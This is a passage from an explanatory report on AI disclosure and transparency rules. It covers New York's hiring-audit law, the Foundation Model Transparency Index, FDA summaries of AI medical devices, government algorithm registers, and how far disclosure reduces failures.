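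Researchers can prove some general properties of a secret model too. FairZK, also from 2025, proves a limit on how differently a model treats two groups, and took just under six minutes for a network with 47 million weights. But a valid proof of a test result doesn't show that the test was sound. The hospital whose X-ray model scored 91% because its training data included most of the test patients could produce a valid proof of that score.

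### The cases nobody hears about

Most of these cases are known because something went wrong. The press rarely reports on an agency that opens its files to reviewers who find nothing alarming, and it may never report on a harmful system that stays closed. The cases can show what a particular kind of access made possible, but they can't be used to estimate how often disclosure would reveal a fault in an ordinary system.

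These cases may make openness look worse than it is. Lighthouse Reports asked Rotterdam and other European cities for similar files, and only Rotterdam handed over its model. Rotterdam then received worldwide criticism for that model, while the cities that refused did not. An official elsewhere could reasonably conclude that refusing is safer.

Amsterdam, unusually, showed outsiders a welfare-fraud model before putting it into regular use. The city chose a type of model that people can read, similar to the one Caruana and colleagues built for pneumonia patients, and consulted outside experts and a council that represents welfare recipients. Early tests showed bias against people without Dutch nationality, which the developers reduced by adjusting the training data. In a 2023 trial on real applications, the model instead wrongly flagged too many Dutch citizens and women, and it was no better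 than caseworkers at finding problems, so the city abandoned it. City staff had found these faults before Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and *Trouw* examined the project with the city's cooperation.

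## What organisations reveal when the law requires disclosure

Amsterdam chose to let outsiders examine its model. Some laws now require organisations to publish information about their AI systems, and researchers have counted how many do so and what they leave out. These counts are fairly good evidence of what gets published, but very weak evidence of whether the systems now fail less often.

### New York's hiring law

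Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, post a summary of the results on their website, and tell candidates that they use them. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The audit produces a number for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

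impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their ratios but doesn't set a minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers in autumn 2023. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the figures may not hold for shops or warehouses.

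### Why a missing audit may not be a violation

Nobody has established that the law covers all 391 of these employers, so it does not follow that 95% of them broke it. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a Spanish employment agency, comes close to that conclusion by describing all 391 as covered.

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two employers use the same résumé-scoring program. One rejects every applicant who scores in the bottom half without reading their résumés, while the other's recruiters give the score no more weight than work experience. Only the first has to publish an audit, and each employer decides for itself whether the law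 covers its use of the program.

Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing:

- The employer doesn't use such a tool.
- It uses one but hasn't heard of the law.
- It has decided that its tool falls outside the law.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit but keeps it private to reduce its legal risk.
- It sends its notices by email or post.
- It has posted the documents where hardly anyone would find them.

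Some employers without a published audit are acting lawfully and others are not, but outsiders can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The compliance rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many employers the law covers. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if the law covered only 20 of the 391 employers, but 6% if it covered 300.

The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs because of the law.

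There is indirect evidence that some employers hide bad results. An employer that posts a ratio below 0.8 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fines. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool. Auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), said that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. The study drew on 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

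### What the posted audits contain

Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios in posted audits, only nine of which were below 0.8. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 and reported that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8.

These results sound contradictory, but most of the difference comes from counting ratios in one study and audits in the other. An audit that covers two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and every combination has 2 + 7 + 14 = 23 ratios. If 2.3% of ratios are below 0.8, as in the first study, and they vary independently, the share of audits with at least one is

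1 − 0.977^23 ≈ 0.41

or about 41%. The rest of the gap could easily come from the larger and later sample.

A single low ratio is also weak evidence of bias. If a tool gives every applicant a 50% chance of being selected, a group of 20 will still have a selection rate below 40% about 13% of the time. But an audit without low ratios isn't strong evidence of fairness either, because 83% of the audits were missing race or sex data for some applicants.

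Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these gaps could change the ratios. Suppose a tool advances 100 of 200 men and 48 of 100 women, so the ratio for women is 0.96, and another 30 applicants don't state their sex. If all 30 were women the tool rejected, the women's rate would fall to 48/130, or 37%, and the ratio to 0.74. If all 30 were women it advanced, the ratio would rise to 1.2. Under assumptions this extreme, 70% of the ratios the researchers could check might have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share was 28%.

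Some audits had little connection to the tool's real use. The law lets an auditor use invented "test data" if there isn't enough historical data, and about one in six audit reports did so. In at least one, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Employers may also pool their data with other users of the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

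Even an audit with complete data can miss discrimination if it looks only at the overall result. *Applied and Filtered* examined an employment agency in Barcelona where women made up 51.5% of the people who registered and 49.8% of those hired, an impact ratio of about 0.93. That would pass the four-fifths rule, which sets the threshold at 0.8. But when the researchers followed applicants through each step, the ratio for shortlisting was below the threshold for mid-salary jobs (0.79) and full-time jobs (0.76). This is one agency in another country, but an audit of overall results in New York could miss disparities in the same way.

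### Who checks the checkers

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had looked at audits from 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the department that enforces the law.

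Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from university and civil-liberties researchers' lists of employers that had posted audits. The city had therefore checked companies that had at least tried to comply, while a company that posted nothing would be checked only if somebody complained. Few people would know to complain, because an applicant who gets no notice has no reason to suspect that a tool was involved.

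The city replied, correctly, that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had hardly looked for any. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including closer reviews of audits and demonstrations of the tools. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, it declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about or to find out why it receives so few complaints.

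### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products, have made most of their disclosures voluntarily. Their record is a useful baseline for judging laws that have only just taken effect.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company states the size of its training data. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

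Companies have reduced their disclosure by less than the fall from 58 to 40 suggests. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, and the team made many of the others stricter. The group of companies also changed, with Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI scored for the first time. In 2024 all 14 companies submitted their own reports, which let them publish new information in the process. In 2025 only seven did, and the team had to search for information about the other six, including Mistral, whose score fell by 37 points.

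Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

| Topic | Average share of indicators met, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% |
| How people use the model | 25% |
| Computing power used in training | 26% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% |

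Companies are most open about rules for their customers and least open about what outsiders would need to check the model. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that would let others repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with its training data, so outsiders can't rule out that the models had been trained on the questions.

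A company that publishes a model's weights isn't necessarily open about other aspects of the model. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek let anyone download the models that the team scored, yet all three companies ranked in the bottom half. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of the model's risks. If so, customers with bargaining power can obtain disclosure without a law, but welfare claimants and job applicants don't have that power.

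Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored 11 points higher on average than those that didn't, probably because companies that already disclosed more were more likely to sign. The code appeared partway through the scoring, and Wan and colleagues think it had no effect on how much companies disclosed that year.

### Public summaries of medical devices

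The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised and publishes a summary of the evidence for each. Researchers therefore know which devices should have a summary, whereas in New York the total number of required disclosures is unknown.

Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the summaries of 691 devices authorised between 1995 and July 2023. They looked for basic facts that a hospital would want before buying:

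| Information | Share of summaries that include it |
|---|---|
| Design of the study | 53.3% |
| Number of people or cases studied | 46.7% |
| Sensitivity (the share of sick patients the device detects) | 24.0% |
| Number of sites | 18.4% |
| Any assessment of bias | 8.7% |
| Demographic make-up of the people studied | 4.5% |

Only six devices had data from a randomised trial, and three reported patient outcomes such as survival. One reason is that about 97% of the devices went through the 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This doesn't always require new clinical evidence, and the older device may never have had rigorous clinical testing.

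When a summary omits a study, the manufacturer may still have done it and the FDA may still have seen it, because the agency receives more than it publishes. But a hospital that has only the summary can't tell whether a device was tested on patients like its own. This matters because a model can fail at a new hospital, as the chest X-ray models did.

Reporting has improved in some respects and worsened in others since 2021, when the FDA recommended more transparency. The share of summaries that included an evaluation of demographic bias rose from 2.5% for devices authorised before 2021 to 19.3% for those authorised from 2021 onward, while the share that reported a safety assessment fell from 36.8% to 13.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices authorised in 2024 and finds that 15.5% of summaries gave race or ethnicity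 and that fewer than a fifth gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients the device correctly clears).

Similar gaps exist in Japan. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* looked at 20 approved products and found none that gave the sex, age and ethnicity or nationality of the people in tests of the software alone. Sixteen gave only the number of cases.

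### Registers of government algorithms

Britain and the Netherlands each keep a public register where government bodies describe the algorithms they use. Both began as voluntary schemes. In February 2024 the British government said it would require central departments to publish records, through policy rather than statute. By January 2025 the register held 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. In an earlier survey by the National Audit Office, 32 of 87 government bodies had said they were already using AI, so the register was probably missing many tools. It's hard to say how many, because departments need to record only tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly.

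The Dutch register opened in December 2022, after the childcare benefits scandal. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations what AI they were using or trying out, and they reported 433 systems. Only about 5% of these were in the register. Registration was not yet a legal duty, so the missing entries were not violations. Unlike Wright's students, the Court of Audit could ask every organisation and get an answer. It also found that organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of their systems, so even a complete register could not have given the public risk assessments for those systems.

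New York City publishes a yearly list of its agencies' algorithms under a separate law, Local Law 35. City & State (2026) reports that a state audit faulted the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools. A city spokesperson responded that the March 2026 list included a record number of tools. That could mean agencies are reporting more fully, or only that they are using more tools.

### Who must disclose what

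| Law | Who discloses | What, and to whom | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly developers | Instructions to organisations that use the system, technical documents to regulators, an entry in an EU database for most listed uses | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and public benefits; 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law |
| EU AI Act, training data | Developers of general-purpose models | A summary of the training data, to the public | 2 August 2025 for new models, with fines possible from August 2026 |
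| California, frontier models (SB 53) | Developers of the most computationally demanding models | A report on each new model and, from the largest developers, a safety framework, to the public; serious incidents to the state | 1 January 2026 |
| California, training data (AB 2013) | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | A summary of the datasets, to the public | 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado (SB 26-189) | Organisations that use automated tools in important decisions about people | Notice of the tool and, after an adverse decision, an account of its role, to the person affected | 1 January 2027 |
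| China, algorithm filing | Providers of recommendation and similar services able to sway public opinion | A filing with a self-assessment to the internet regulator, part of which becomes public | 1 March 2022 |

An amendment to the EU AI Act in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those on human oversight, so nobody can yet measure whether companies comply with them. The training-data summaries are already due, but they describe data collections and the main websites rather than individual works, so a novelist or a patient would not learn from one whether a model had trained on a particular book or letter.

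Colorado's law replaces one from 2024 that never took effect. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new law drops the earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The remaining requirements are mostly about disclosure. A person who receives an unfavourable decision must get a description of the tool's role in it within 30 days, CFO Dive reports. When the governor signed the law in May 2026, a pending lawsuit by x.AI could still have delayed it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

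The Colorado law has a broad definition, which the law firm Proskauer quotes as covering technology whose output is used to "make, guide, or assist a decision" about an individual. But the duties apply only when the tool "materially influences" an important decision. As in New York, whether it does depends on what happens inside the organisation, so a person who receives no notice may not know whether the organisation used no tool, used one in a minor role, or broke the law.

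Legislators could make such gaps easier to interpret. The EU AI Act lets a developer conclude that a system in a listed category isn't high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow clerical task, but the developer must document its reasons and show them to a regulator on request. New York could similarly make large employers declare whether they use a hiring tool and, if they think the law doesn't cover it, explain why. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency for a central public archive. This would have saved the researchers hundreds of hours of searching, and it would stop employers from replacing an old audit with a new one at the same web address, as some have done.

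### Seeing a system without being able to change it

*Seeing without knowing* (2018), by the media scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, argues that transparency is a poor substitute for accountability. People who can see a system may still not understand it, because understanding often comes from using and testing it and watching how it responds. People who do understand it may have no power to change it. An organisation can also bury the important facts under a mass of trivial ones, and a description can go out of date as the system changes. The paper recommends studying the software, staff and institutions together instead of trying to look inside the algorithm alone.

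Local Law 144 fits this argument closely. The audits it requires are hard to find, and Wright and colleagues judged that none of them explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply. An applicant who did understand an audit's ratios could do little except apply somewhere else, because the law doesn't oblige an employer to offer another way of being assessed or to fix a tool with a low ratio.

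In *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, Lui and Wang (2026) hypothesise that FDA summaries have a similar weakness, with plenty of technical and procedural detail but little that helps a reader assess fairness. This still needs testing, but the figures from Lin and colleagues are consistent with it, since about half of the summaries cite international technical standards and fewer than a tenth assess bias.

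The best-known evidence on the other side comes from tests of programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the error rates of three commercial programs, from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. The programs were nearly always right about lighter-skinned men but wrong about up to 35% of darker-skinned women. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test later that year, all three companies had released new versions, whose error rates for darker-skinned women were 18 to 30 percentage points lower. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not included, were wrong about 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women.

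This is unusually good evidence that publishing a fault can lead companies to correct it, but it isn't conclusive. Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in the first round, and the three named companies knew what kind of photographs to prepare for, so they may have improved more on this test than in ordinary use.

The case doesn't really contradict Ananny and Crawford. No company had disclosed anything about how its program worked. Outsiders with black-box access compared what the programs did on the same photographs and named the companies, which were able to fix the fault. New York's audits mostly lack these advantages. They use different data, often don't identify the version of the tool, and come from employers who usually rent the software and can't repair it. The law would probably put more pressure on the vendors, who can repair it, if it applied to them directly and required them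 to use comparable data.

### Evidence of fewer failures

A company's fix may not eliminate a fault. The Austin school district's camera records helped prompt a recall of Waymo's software, but the cars still passed some stopped school buses afterward. To show that a disclosure law works, researchers would have to show that fewer failures occurred after it took effect than would have occurred without it.

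Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can know whether, under Local Law 144, discrimination has fallen, risen or only become harder to monitor. One employer stopped using its tools for New York jobs. Whether applicants benefited depends on how fairly its recruiters choose, which no law requires anyone to audit.

Among medical devices authorised before 2021, 7.1% had at least one reported adverse event, compared with 2.0% of those authorised since. The lower rate is weak evidence that the FDA's 2021 recommendations worked, because devices that have been on sale for less time usually have fewer failures on record. When Lin and colleagues collected the reports in November 2024, the newer devices had been on sale for less than four years and some of the older ones for more than twenty.

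Reports of harm do seem to accompany recalls. Manufacturers had recalled 39% of the devices with a reported adverse event, compared with 4% of the others. Some of the reports may have prompted the recalls, though a serious fault could also cause both independently. These reports describe things going wrong, so they are very different from the summaries that manufacturers write before a device goes on sale.

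Researchers also can't judge a disclosure law by counting the failures that organisations disclose under it. If a company has 100 failures a year and reports 20, a law that cuts failures to 80 and raises the reporting rate to 75% will triple the reported count to 60, even though it has prevented a fifth of the failures. To measure the law's effect, researchers need data on failures from another source.

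For hiring, that source could be an experiment. Researchers could send employers pairs of fictitious applications that are identical except for a name suggesting a different sex or race. They would do this inside and outside a law's territory, before and after the law takes effect. If the gap in responses narrowed more inside the territory than outside, the law would be a likely reason. New York's law took effect more than three years ago, so researchers would have to rely on applications that someone happened to send before then. They can still collect a first round for Colorado's law until the end of December 2026.
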